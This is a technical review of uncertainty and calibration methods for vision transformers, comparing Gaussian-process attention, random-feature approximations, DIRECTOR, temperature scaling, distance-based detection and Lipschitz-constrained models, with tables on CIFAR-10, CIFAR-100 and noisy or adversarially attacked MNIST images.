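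$$Y = \mathcal{K}_{QO}(\mathcal{K}_{OO} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{OK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}Z.$$

Here $O$ is a set of $n$ latent points, which the network computes from the tokens, and $Z$ again contains rescaled values. The formula passes information from the keys to the latent points and from there to the queries. It requires two matrix inversions and has cubic complexity. A sparse version with $m$ inducing points reduces this to $m^3 + n^2m$, and Bui and colleagues used $m = 16$ for images of 64 tokens. Since both functions take their values from the same GP, one could also skip the latent points and condition one function directly on the other, which requires only one inversion.

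In the published algorithm, each attention block passes only its mean to the next block. The uncertainty goes into an extra term in the training loss, which favours weights that make the input and output of attention fit closely. The uncertainty can therefore change what the network learns, but at test time the confidence comes from an ordinary softmax on the final logits.

The image experiments of Bui and colleagues mainly concern corrupted photographs and unknown classes. On familiar English sentences, separate projections did not improve grammatical judgements. The correlation between predicted and true labels was 0.265 for the full model, 0.277 for the sparse model and 0.288 for SGPA. The full model's ECE was slightly lower than SGPA's (0.236 versus 0.257), but the sparse model's was higher (0.293).

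### Random Fourier features

Mahfoozi and colleagues reduce the cost further by approximating the kernel. A Gaussian kernel between $a$ and $b$ equals the average of $\cos(\omega^{\top}(a-b))$ over random frequencies $\omega$ from a suitable Gaussian distribution. The identity

$$\cos(\omega^{\top}(a-b)) = \cos(\omega^{\top}a)\cos(\omega^{\top}b) + \sin(\omega^{\top}a)\sin(\omega^{\top}b)$$

turns this average into a dot product. With 32 frequencies, each token gets a vector $\phi$ of $M = 64$ cosines and sines, and the dot product of two such vectors approximates the kernel. If the rows of $\Phi$ contain these vectors for all the keys, the output and variance for a query $q$ become

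$$y = \phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}V, \qquad v = \sigma^2\,\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\phi_q.$$

The matrix to invert is now 64 by 64, however many tokens the image has. Total computation grows as $nM^2$, which is linear in $n$. This method, RFF-GPA, still uses the same projection for queries and keys. A variant, RFF-CGP, applies the same approximation to the correlated GPs of Bui and colleagues and keeps the projections separate.

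The approximation is rather coarse. For two distant tokens whose true kernel value is zero, an average over 32 random cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.125. In addition, a GP with 64 features can be uncertain in only 64 directions. The CIFAR-10 images in this study have 256 tokens each, enough to determine most of those directions. A query far from every key could therefore still have a low variance.

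The training objective also does little to keep the variance from shrinking. Mahfoozi and colleagues learn the mean and spread of the frequencies but set the approximate posterior equal to the prior, so the KL term is zero and cannot stop the distribution from becoming too narrow. They report that a more flexible posterior was unstable and tended to collapse to the prior.

### What the methods cost

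| Method | Query and key projections | Cost for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GP attention | Tied | $n^3$ |
| SGPA, first version | Tied | $n^3$ |
| SGPA with global keys | Tied | $n^2m$, plus $m^3$ once |
| KEP-SVGP | Separate | Linear after projection, or quadratic with concatenation |
| Correlated GPs | Separate | $n^3$ |
| Sparse correlated GPs | Separate | $n^2m + m^3$ |
| RFF-GPA | Tied | $nM^2$ |
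| RFF-CGP | Separate | $nM^2$ |

Mahfoozi and colleagues tested a single attention block on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The sparse correlated GP ran out of memory beyond 512 tokens and SGPA beyond 1,024, while both random-feature methods ran with 4,096 tokens.

Most image classifiers need far fewer tokens. ViT-Base has 197, so $n^3$ is about 7.6 million and $nM^2$ is about 0.8 million. Cubic inversions across its 144 heads would take roughly 1.1 billion operations, compared with about 17 billion for multiplying the tokens by the network's weights. Inversions run less efficiently than multiplications on graphics cards, but cubic scaling is a much smaller problem for a standard ViT than for long documents. With 64 tokens and 64 features, $nM^2$ and $n^3$ are equal. The linear scaling is also per pass, and Mahfoozi and colleagues average ten passes per image in their CIFAR-10 evaluation.

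### Accuracy and calibration on clean CIFAR-10

In the main comparison by Mahfoozi and colleagues, all models are transformers with five blocks and a width of 128, trained from scratch. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 71.5% | 0.837 | 0.065 |
| With temperature scaling | 71.5% | 0.814 | 0.062 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.3% | 0.819 | 0.064 |
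| SGPA | 66.5% | 0.948 | 0.025 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7% | 0.802 | 0.066 |
| RFF-GPA | 75.9% | 0.713 | 0.046 |

SGPA had the lowest ECE, 0.025 compared with 0.065 for the ordinary transformer, but it misclassified about 500 more of the 10,000 test images and had the worst NLL. Its confidence matched its accuracy better because both were lower, and few users would accept less accuracy for better calibration. RFF-GPA improved ECE, accuracy and NLL over the ordinary transformer.

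The comparison also suggests that separate query and key projections may not be important for images. RFF-GPA ties queries and keys, yet it was more accurate than RFF-CGP on CIFAR-10, house numbers and pictures of clothing. RFF-CGP did better on two of three text datasets. Relations between words may depend more on direction than relations between image patches do, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

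SGPA did not lose this much accuracy in Chen and Li's own experiments. They trained a similar small ViT without data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and a somewhat larger one with it.

| Method | Accuracy, no augmentation | NLL | Accuracy, augmentation | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.4% | 2.29 | 89.0% | 0.61 |
| Kernel attention | 78.1% | 1.34 | 84.4% | 0.47 |
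| With temperature scaling | 78.1% | 0.83 | 84.4% | 0.46 |
| With Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1% | 0.78 | 84.4% | 0.45 |
| SGPA | 77.9% | 0.70 | 84.8% | 0.45 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.4% | 0.69 | 86.5% | 0.41 |

Without augmentation, SGPA was almost as accurate as plain kernel attention, with half the NLL and less than a third of the ECE. Chen and Li started SGPA from the weights of a partly trained ordinary network, which may explain why it did better than in the later study by Mahfoozi and colleagues. The number of inducing points probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chen and Li got the same accuracy with 32 as with the 16 that Mahfoozi and colleagues used.

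Augmentation removed most of SGPA's advantage, leaving its NLL at 0.449, compared with 0.454 for dropout and 0.455 for temperature scaling. Softmax attention was less accurate than kernel attention without augmentation but almost five points more accurate with it. Mahfoozi and colleagues avoided strong augmentation, so RFF-GPA's lead over the ordinary transformer may not hold under the usual training recipe.

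All of these networks have far lower accuracy than the 98.1% that Dosovitskiy and colleagues' pretrained ViT-Base reached on CIFAR-10. Chen and Li did not pretrain SGPA because of the computation required, and no existing pretrained network used its kernel.

### What happens between attention blocks

Placing a GP in each attention layer models uncertainty in only part of a transformer. The layer normalization and MLP between attention blocks have fixed weights. SGPA and RFF-GPA pass random samples through these layers, so variation in one attention output can reach the next block. But the samples contain only the uncertainty added by the attention layers, and none about the MLP's weights, which in ViT-Base make up two thirds of the weights in each layer's large matrices.

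Layer normalization also removes part of the variation. If one sample of a token has the entries 1 and −1 and another has 3 and −3, normalization turns both into 1 and −1. The difference in scale is lost from the input to the next block and remains only in the residual connection. The next GP then treats its sampled input as exact, so its variance formula does not include the uncertainty from earlier layers.

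Dao and colleagues argue that these deterministic segments interrupt the flow of uncertainty, and note that it is unclear which distribution over functions would suit an MLP. On CIFAR-10, they found that the correlation between early and late features fell quickly when all seven attention layers used KEP-SVGP. They take this as a sign that separate GPs lose the relations that training established between layers.

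### DIRECTOR

Their method, DIRECTOR, first moves the boundaries between blocks, so that each MLP belongs with the attention layer after it. The computation stays the same, but every block now ends with attention, whose output has a Gaussian distribution if the attention layer is a GP. The preceding MLP and normalization become part of the function that computes its mean and covariance. A residual connection only shifts the mean. With $X_T$ as the embedded image and $X_0$ as the final features, each step is

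$$p(X_{t-1} \mid X_t) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(m_t(X_t), \Sigma_t(X_t)\bigr).$$

Diffusion models also use a chain of Gaussian steps, turning noise into an image through many small random changes. They use the same network for every step, with the step number as an extra input. DIRECTOR trains one transformer block in this way to replace the whole stack. The block receives $X_t$ and $t$ and predicts the mean and variance of $X_{t-1}$.

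The original network stays frozen while the new block is trained with three losses. The first is the squared distance between the predicted mean and the original mean at each step. The second compares the predicted standard deviations with a matrix square root of the original covariance. The third is the usual classification loss, computed on the final features after the block has run through all the steps. At test time, the block runs repeatedly, and each step adds random variation to the input of the next, so uncertainty from earlier steps can affect later ones.

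DIRECTOR is therefore a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate a trained one. For the seven-layer ViTs in the main experiments, the new network has 2.7 million parameters instead of 6.2 million. Training it took 1.75 hours, on top of the 3.85 hours for the ordinary ViT. The next table shows the results on clean CIFAR-10 before and after DIRECTOR, averaged over five runs.

| Original network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AURC |
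|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 83.8% → 85.7% | 12.51% → 9.67% | 1.09 → 0.69 | 4.05 → 3.10 |
| KEP-SVGP in the last layer | 84.5% → 86.5% | 10.93% → 8.61% | 0.82 → 0.61 | 3.52 → 2.78 |
| KEP-SVGP in all layers | 82.7% → 84.7% | 6.95% → 5.18% | 0.59 → 0.48 | 4.46 → 3.47 |
| SGPA | 75.6% → 82.7% | 1.92% → 4.53% | 0.71 → 0.53 | 8.41 → 4.47 |

Using KEP-SVGP in all layers had a similar but milder tradeoff to SGPA's. It almost halved the ordinary ViT's ECE, but it was about one point less accurate than the ViT and slightly worse at ranking its errors. DIRECTOR improved every measure for every network except SGPA's ECE, which rose.

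Better propagation of uncertainty does not explain all of these gains. DIRECTOR also improved an ordinary ViT, which has no fitted GP variance to copy. The new network's shared weights and extra training on the labels may both help a small model without pretraining. In a smaller test that started from the ordinary ViT, Dao and colleagues replaced the separate variances with fuller covariances. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 81.6% and ECE rose from 9.0% to 10.7%, although the change should have helped if richer uncertainty were the main cause of the gains.

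Simpler methods are also competitive. Temperature scaling reduced the ordinary ViT's ECE to 9.22% and its NLL to 0.66, both slightly better than DIRECTOR on the same network. But when Dao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both models, DIRECTOR had the lower ECE, 5.68% against 9.20%. An ensemble of ordinary ViTs reached 87.2% accuracy, an ECE of 2.70% and an AURC of 2.52, better than any single DIRECTOR model in the table, but it required several times the computation.

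In an appendix, Dao and colleagues applied DIRECTOR to a full-size ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. ECE fell from 18.02% to 1.61% and NLL from 0.256 to 0.112, while the parameter count fell from 86 million to 50 million. Accuracy also fell, from 97.88% to 97.17%, so the model made about a third more errors.

The original network's ECE of 18% is unusual for such an accurate model and must come mainly from underconfidence. With 97.88% accuracy, even 100% confidence on every image would give an ECE of only 2.12%. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 15.9 of the 18 points, with average confidence between about 80% and 84%. Sharpening the probabilities with a single temperature might correct much of this without reducing accuracy. Dao and colleagues report neither a temperature-scaled version of this ViT-Base nor the variation between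 runs, so the result shows that DIRECTOR can run at this scale but not that it calibrates a pretrained ViT better than a single fitted temperature would.

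## Deterministic baselines: confidence, temperature scaling and distance

Scaling the logits by a single fitted temperature is one of several ways to estimate uncertainty with fixed weights and little computation. Most of these methods work on a pretrained ViT without retraining and need only one forward pass per image. Methods that use a weight distribution or a Gaussian process (GP) have to outperform these deterministic baselines to justify their extra computation.

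### Softmax confidence and entropy

Softmax confidence and predictive entropy need only the logits and take almost no time to compute. Each gives one number per image, but only entropy depends on how the probability not assigned to the top class is spread over the other classes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats.

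Both scores measure how close an image is to the boundary between classes, not how close it is to the training images. Suppose a two-class network has one feature $z$, its logits differ by $2z$, and all training images have $z$ near −1 or 1. The confidence is 0.88 at $z = 1$ and 0.99995 at $z = 5$, where there are no training images. In a ViT, the final layer normalization limits the length of the feature vector, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1, but an unfamiliar image can still produce features that strongly favour one class.

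### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed as a remedy for overconfidence, divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Temperature scaling finds the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the logits and true labels of held-out images. For logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

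| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Suppose every held-out image has these three logits, though not always for the same classes. The class with the highest logit is correct for 63% of the images, the next for 23% and the last for 14%. The ordinary softmax then has an average NLL of 1.05. A temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.90, the lowest value possible at any temperature.

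Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Logits of 3, 1 and 1 give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of 3, 1.8 and −5 give 0.77. At a temperature of 2, these confidences become 0.58 and 0.64. The first image's confidence falls further because it has two competing classes, and softening the probabilities raises both of theirs.

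Temperature scaling fits a single number, which takes little time and does not slow prediction. But it uses the same temperature for every image, so it cannot lower confidence only for images that look unusual. It may not help with abstention either. On the ViT-Base tested by Wieczorek and colleagues, it reduced coverage at a 0.5% error rate from 39.2% to 37.4%. Hekler and colleagues also found that, for some networks, a temperature fitted on clean images made calibration worse on severely corrupted ones.

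### Distance in a pretrained network's features

Recognising unfamiliar images requires some measure of familiarity. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, asked which prediction has the best worst-case Brier score if nothing is known about the labels of unfamiliar images. With $K$ classes and a probability $r$ that the image is familiar, the answer is

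$$p(y \mid x) = r\,p(y \mid x, \text{familiar}) + (1-r)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

If a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and $r$ is 0.5, the best prediction for that class is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. An ordinary softmax does not estimate $r$, but distance to the training data can serve as a rough substitute.

The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features $f$, taken just before the last layer, with the mean features $m_k$ of each class:

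$$d(x) = \min_k\,(f - m_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f - m_k).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary around their class means, and all classes share it. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance for the first feature and 16 for the second. A deviation therefore counts for more if it is unusual among training images.

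Computing the means and covariance takes one pass over the training images. For ViT-Base on ImageNet, they contain about 1.4 million numbers, less than 2% of the network's parameter count. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to the closest training images. It does not assume the features are Gaussian, but it requires storing about a billion numbers for the 1.3 million ImageNet training images. Both methods output a distance, so a user who wants class probabilities must still calibrate the softmax.

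How well this works depends heavily on the pretrained network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Images from unknown classes also passed 31.3% of the time with a ViT-Base and 58.2% of the time with SwinV2-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. SwinV2-B did worse despite its higher ImageNet accuracy (87.1% compared with 84.5%).

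They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In SwinV2-B, lengths vary far more than they would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance, and images with short feature vectors get small distances whether or not they are familiar. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector can miss even these. DeiT3, another ViT with the same patch size, also violated the shared-covariance assumption, so the cause is not just the architecture. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. This requires no retraining, so the normalized distance is a strong baseline for detecting unknown classes.

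### SNGP and distance-preserving layers

Like last-layer Laplace, a distance score fails if the network maps a strange image and an ordinary one to the same features, which is called feature collapse. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues is designed to prevent this during training. It limits how much the layers can stretch or squeeze distances and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process.

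A function is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ limits how much it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. SNGP also needs a lower limit, so that different inputs stay apart. For the hidden layers $h$, the two conditions together are

$$L_1\|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2\|x - x'\|, \qquad L_1 > 0.$$

Spectral normalization enforces the upper limit by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. The lower limit relies on residual connections. If a block adds $g(x)$ to its input $x$, and $g$ can stretch distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, then the block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$.

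With $c = 0.95$, two inputs at distance 1 remain at least 0.05 apart after one block. After ten blocks, the guaranteed distance is only about $10^{-13}$, so the guarantee alone does little to keep inputs apart in a deep network. A smaller $c$ gives a stronger guarantee but restricts what the network can learn. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the need to tune this bound carefully as an obstacle to using SNGP.

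The GP output layer uses random Fourier features, as RFF-GPA does, and a Laplace approximation. It returns a mean and a variance for the logits, and the variance grows with distance from the training features. By default, SNGP shrinks the logits according to their variance, so unfamiliar images get more even probabilities. Prediction takes one forward pass, but the network must be trained with the new constraints.

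SNGP works well on convolutional networks. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the original results for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100. SNGP had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025, compared with 0.085 for the ordinary network and 0.021 for a deep ensemble. All three had an accuracy of about 80%, but the ensemble's NLL was much better than SNGP's (0.666 versus 0.847).

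The same method failed on a pretrained ViT. Mühlematter and colleagues obtained 32.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary ViT. They attribute the failure to attention, which has no Lipschitz bound. However, training accuracy also stopped at about 42%, and a missing bound does not explain why the network could not fit its training images. Spectral normalization may have destroyed useful features by changing the pretrained weights. Applying it only to the MLP layers gave similar results, so constraining the attention weights cannot be the whole explanation.

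The GP output layer may be useful without spectral normalization. *Uncertainty Estimation in Deterministic Vision Transformer* (Ye, Ma and Cao, 2023), an AAAI workshop paper, kept only the GP layer from SNGP in its comparison on a small ViT. In the follow-up paper, SNGP on a six-layer transformer lowered the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.697 to 0.493 and raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.755 to 0.828.

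### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention can stretch distances by any factor if its inputs are unbounded. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $s$ and $-s$, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three and its output is 0. If it moves slightly, its output changes at a rate of

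$$\frac{1 + 2s^2}{3}.$$

This rate increases as the other tokens move farther apart, from 1 for $s = 1$ to 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. With $s = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 shifts its output from 0 to 5.8, because most of the attention now goes to the token at 10.

Images have bounded pixel values, so this proof does not rule out a bound for an actual ViT. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded region is not a serious limitation in practice. Layer normalization also limits the size of the tokens that enter each attention block. But a finite bound can still be too large to be useful. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound for attention grows with the number and size of the tokens.

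Preventing feature collapse requires a lower bound, so an upper bound alone would not be enough. A ViT's final layer normalization has no residual connection around it and gives nearly the same output for a token $x$ as for $3x$. A standard ViT therefore lacks the distance guarantee that SNGP relies on, even if its attention satisfies both bounds.

### Distance-based attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and use the same projection for both. In the three-token example with $s = 10$, the first token would then attend almost entirely to itself, and moving it to 0.1 would change its output by about 0.1. This L2 attention has a Lipschitz bound for inputs of any size.

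Ye, Ma and Cao start from the same squared distance and also divide it by the size of the inputs:

$$s_{ij} = -\alpha\,\frac{\|x_iW_Q - x_jW_K\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_k\|x_k\|}.$$

Here $\|Q\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared query entries. The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharply attention can focus and needs tuning. In the follow-up paper, raising it from 1 to 100 increased a small transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.4% to 66.0%, while 1,000 gave 62.1%. The full model, called TGP, adds SNGP's GP output layer. These are its main results.

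| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, Wide-ResNet | 95.9% | 0.018 | 79.9% | 0.025 | 0.847 |
| Deep ensemble, Wide-ResNet | 96.6% | 0.010 | 80.2% | 0.021 | 0.666 |
| TGP, ViT | 97.2% | 0.012 | 85.2% | 0.018 | 0.538 |

TGP separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.967 for the ensemble and 0.940 for SNGP. It was worse than SNGP at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 images, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.777 versus 0.801.

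The models in the table differ in more than attention. Ye, Ma and Cao copied the Wide-ResNet results from earlier papers, but they pretrained TGP on ImageNet and enlarged the CIFAR images to 224 by 224 pixels. An ordinary ViT with the same pretraining might also beat a Wide-ResNet. The size of the ensemble is also unclear, because it has five networks in the workshop paper and ten in the follow-up, with the same results.

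Ye and colleagues ran a better test in the follow-up. They changed only the attention formula and compared networks with about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-100. ECE was 0.066 for dot-product attention, 0.048 for L2 attention and 0.018 for their own formula. NLL improved less, from 0.580 for dot-product attention to 0.538. They report the best test values reached during training, which favours methods whose calibration fluctuates, but the result still suggests that the attention formula affects calibration.

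Mühlematter and colleagues tested the method independently on photographs of skin lesions. It reached 74.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.053, compared with 84.1% and 0.139 for an ordinary ViT. L2 attention had similar accuracy, at 74.1%. Pretrained attention weights were learned for dot products, so changing the formula probably wastes much of that training.

### A Lipschitz-constrained Bayesian head

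One way to keep the pretrained attention is to constrain only the layers after it. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last layer of a small pretrained ViT with two Bayesian linear layers and a ReLU between them. Spectral normalization divides the mean and standard deviation of each weight by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The model, LipB-ViT, averages 50 samples and uses the spread of the predicted probability as its uncertainty.

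The bound applies only to the head, and only approximately. The lower limit assumes that pretraining has kept the ViT from mapping different images to nearly the same features.

Schäfer and colleagues trained models on four medical and industrial datasets and swapped the labels of some visually similar images. The table shows accuracy on clean validation images before and after swapping 15% of the training labels.

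| Model | Correct labels | 15% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Bayesian head, no constraint | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| LipB-ViT | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary ViT with co-teaching | 97.3% | 92.3% |

Co-teaching trains two networks that select likely clean examples for each other. It gave an ordinary ViT the best accuracy with swapped labels. The constrained and unconstrained heads differed by only 0.6 points, while results varied by about 3 points across runs and datasets.

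A simple distance score also found the swapped labels better than LipB-ViT's uncertainty did, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.84. The score compares each image's label with those of its ten nearest images, using features from a convolutional network. Combining it with LipB-ViT's uncertainty gave 0.94. The ordinary ViT kept the most accuracy on noisy and attacked images. The constraint made almost no difference to the Bayesian head's accuracy or confidence on these images, but it made the uncertainty vary less between training runs and datasets.

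### How well calibrated ordinary ViTs are

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that ViTs were well calibrated. A year later, in *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction*, Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues found ViTs better calibrated than convolutional networks on two other tasks, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel). Calibration did not depend on model size in their tests, and they concluded that architecture was the main factor.

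Newer measurements do not support such a general rule. In Hekler and colleagues' ImageNet test, the ViT was better calibrated than the convolutional ConvNeXt before temperature scaling but worse after it, with an ECE of 0.021 against ConvNeXt's 0.016. BEiT and EVA, two newer vision transformers, were underconfident before scaling, as was ConvNeXt. This suggests that pretraining and regularization matter at least as much as the choice between attention and convolution.

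ViTs also lost their advantage on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT. The underconfident brain-scan models in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* had fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine training runs.

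Adapting a model after pretraining can change its calibration even more. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested a ViT-Base version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on four difficult variants of ImageNet. Without any fine-tuning, CLIP had 57.2% accuracy and an average ECE of 5.0%. TPS, a method that adapts the model to the test images, raised accuracy to 63.2% but also raised ECE to 28.5%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 14.1%. A ViT's calibration therefore has to be measured again after every adaptation.

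### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing calibration fairly first requires models with equal accuracy, because ECE can fall while accuracy drops, as with SGPA on CIFAR-10 and distance-based attention on skin lesions. Researchers can compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, but they should choose them using validation images, not test images.

Compared models should also have the same pretraining, since more pretraining images alone can raise a ViT's accuracy by several points. A Bayesian ViT with ImageNet pretraining should therefore be compared with an ordinary ViT that started from the same weights. Even Hekler and colleagues' ImageNet comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, since their ViT was pretrained on a much larger dataset than their ResNet.

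Comparing methods at equal compute matters because an ordinary network could also use the extra time. If a Bayesian method runs the whole network ten times, the natural baselines are an ensemble of ten networks and a single larger ViT that takes as long to run. Training time matters too, especially for ensembles.

Every method should get temperature scaling fitted on the same held-out images, including Bayesian averages and ensembles, which can be underconfident. Mühlematter and colleagues found that scaling made their LoRA ensemble almost perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100. The test of attention formulas on CIFAR-100 controlled for accuracy and architecture but did not include temperature scaling, which fits only one number and might have closed much of the gap between an ECE of 0.066 and one of 0.018. The ECE must also be computed with the same bins for every method. Hekler and colleagues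 use 15 bins with equal numbers of images, while Mühlematter and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, so their values are not directly comparable.

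## The Bayes-ViT experiment with noise and attacks

Karim and Dera ran the most direct test of whether moment propagation makes a ViT more robust. They compared an ordinary ViT with Bayes-ViT, which propagates a full covariance matrix for each token, on noisy and attacked images. They concluded that Bayes-ViT classifies more of these images correctly and that users can tell from its output variance when it is likely to fail. Some of the accuracy gains are large, but they are hard to interpret because of weaknesses in the baseline and the attacks.

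### Design and accuracy

Karim and Dera trained both models on clean images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The MNIST networks have five transformer layers and 4-pixel patches and trained for 300 passes through the data. The Fashion-MNIST networks have seven layers and 8-pixel patches and trained for 500 passes. All the networks have 64 hidden units.

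At test time, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images or altered them with FGSM or PGD attacks. They do not state the units of the noise levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack at level 0.05 can change each pixel value by up to about 13 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Change | Level | MNIST, Bayes-ViT | MNIST, ordinary ViT | Fashion, Bayes-ViT | Fashion, ordinary ViT |
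|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.08 | 88.1 | 82.44 | 79.9 |
| Gaussian | 0.05 | 90.01 | 85.57 | 81.60 | 79.2 |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 89.53 | 84.57 | 75.40 | 72.4 |
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 86.50 | 78.22 | 52.20 | 47.7 |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 89.43 | 85.7 | 81.10 | 79.23 |
| FGSM | 0.005 | 89.43 | 84.88 | 77.97 | 76.05 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 89.35 | 83.51 | 70.50 | 69.4 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 87.01 | 56.52 | 51.50 | 28.9 |
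| PGD | 0.001 | 89.59 | 86.07 | 82.00 | 79.01 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 89.53 | 85.12 | 80.30 | 77.2 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 89.34 | 85.0 | 78.60 | 73.2 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 88.59 | 80.92 | 68.00 | 45.9 |

Bayes-ViT is ahead in every row. Its biggest lead is on MNIST under the strongest FGSM attack, where it loses 3 points of accuracy and the ordinary ViT loses almost 32. On Fashion-MNIST, it leads by about 22 points under both of the strongest attacks.

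The results for random noise are less impressive on Fashion-MNIST. At the highest noise level, Bayes-ViT leads the ordinary ViT by 4.5 points, but more than half of that lead was already there on clean images, since Bayes-ViT loses 30 points and the ordinary ViT loses 32. Under FGSM at 0.01, the lead is 1.1 points, smaller than on clean images.

### The output variance

Karim and Dera measure uncertainty by the output variance of the predicted class and plot it against the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the ratio of image power to noise power. At 20 decibels (dB) the image has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Karim and Dera report that the variance increases significantly as the SNR falls, especially for adversarial changes, and they see this increase as a warning signal for users.

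However, a rising curve doesn't show how well the variance separates individual images. Karim and Dera report no AUROC or other detection metric, no expected calibration error (ECE) and no selective risk. They also don't compare the variance with the ordinary ViT's softmax confidence, which may also fall under the same conditions.

On MNIST, a steep rise in uncertainty might even be unhelpful. PGD at 0.05 lowers Bayes-ViT's accuracy by only 1.5 points, so most of the attacked images flagged as uncertain would still be classified correctly. Flagging them would help detect attacks but not decide which predictions to reject.

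### The convolutional networks behind Bayes-ViT

The claims about Bayes-ViT follow earlier results from convolutional networks. Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2021) tested two propagation methods in *PremiUm-CNN*. The first, exVDP, linearizes the activation functions, as Bayes-ViT does. The second, unVDP, passes a small set of points, placed symmetrically around the mean, through each activation function and computes the mean and covariance of the outputs.

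On MNIST, all the networks had one convolutional layer and about 98% accuracy on clean images. Under a medium FGSM attack, accuracy fell to 14.7% for the ordinary network, 45.9% for Bayes by Backprop, 84.4% for exVDP and 84.9% for unVDP. The attacks were designed to make the networks classify every image as a 3. About 10% of the images are 3s, so even a perfect attack would leave accuracy at about 10%.

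The experiments also included deeper networks on CIFAR-10. VDP-ResNet combines linearized propagation with an 18-layer residual network. The table shows accuracy under white-box attacks, including PGD with up to 40 steps.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, medium | PGD, medium | FGSM, high | PGD, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exVDP | 91.8% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| unVDP | 91.7% | 83.4% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
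| Dropout network | 91.7% | 65.9% | 54.7% | 56.9% | 42.9% |
| VDP-ResNet | 90.0% | 83.6% | 78.4% | 79.1% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet | 91.1% | 56.1% | 23.3% | 47.5% | 13.8% |

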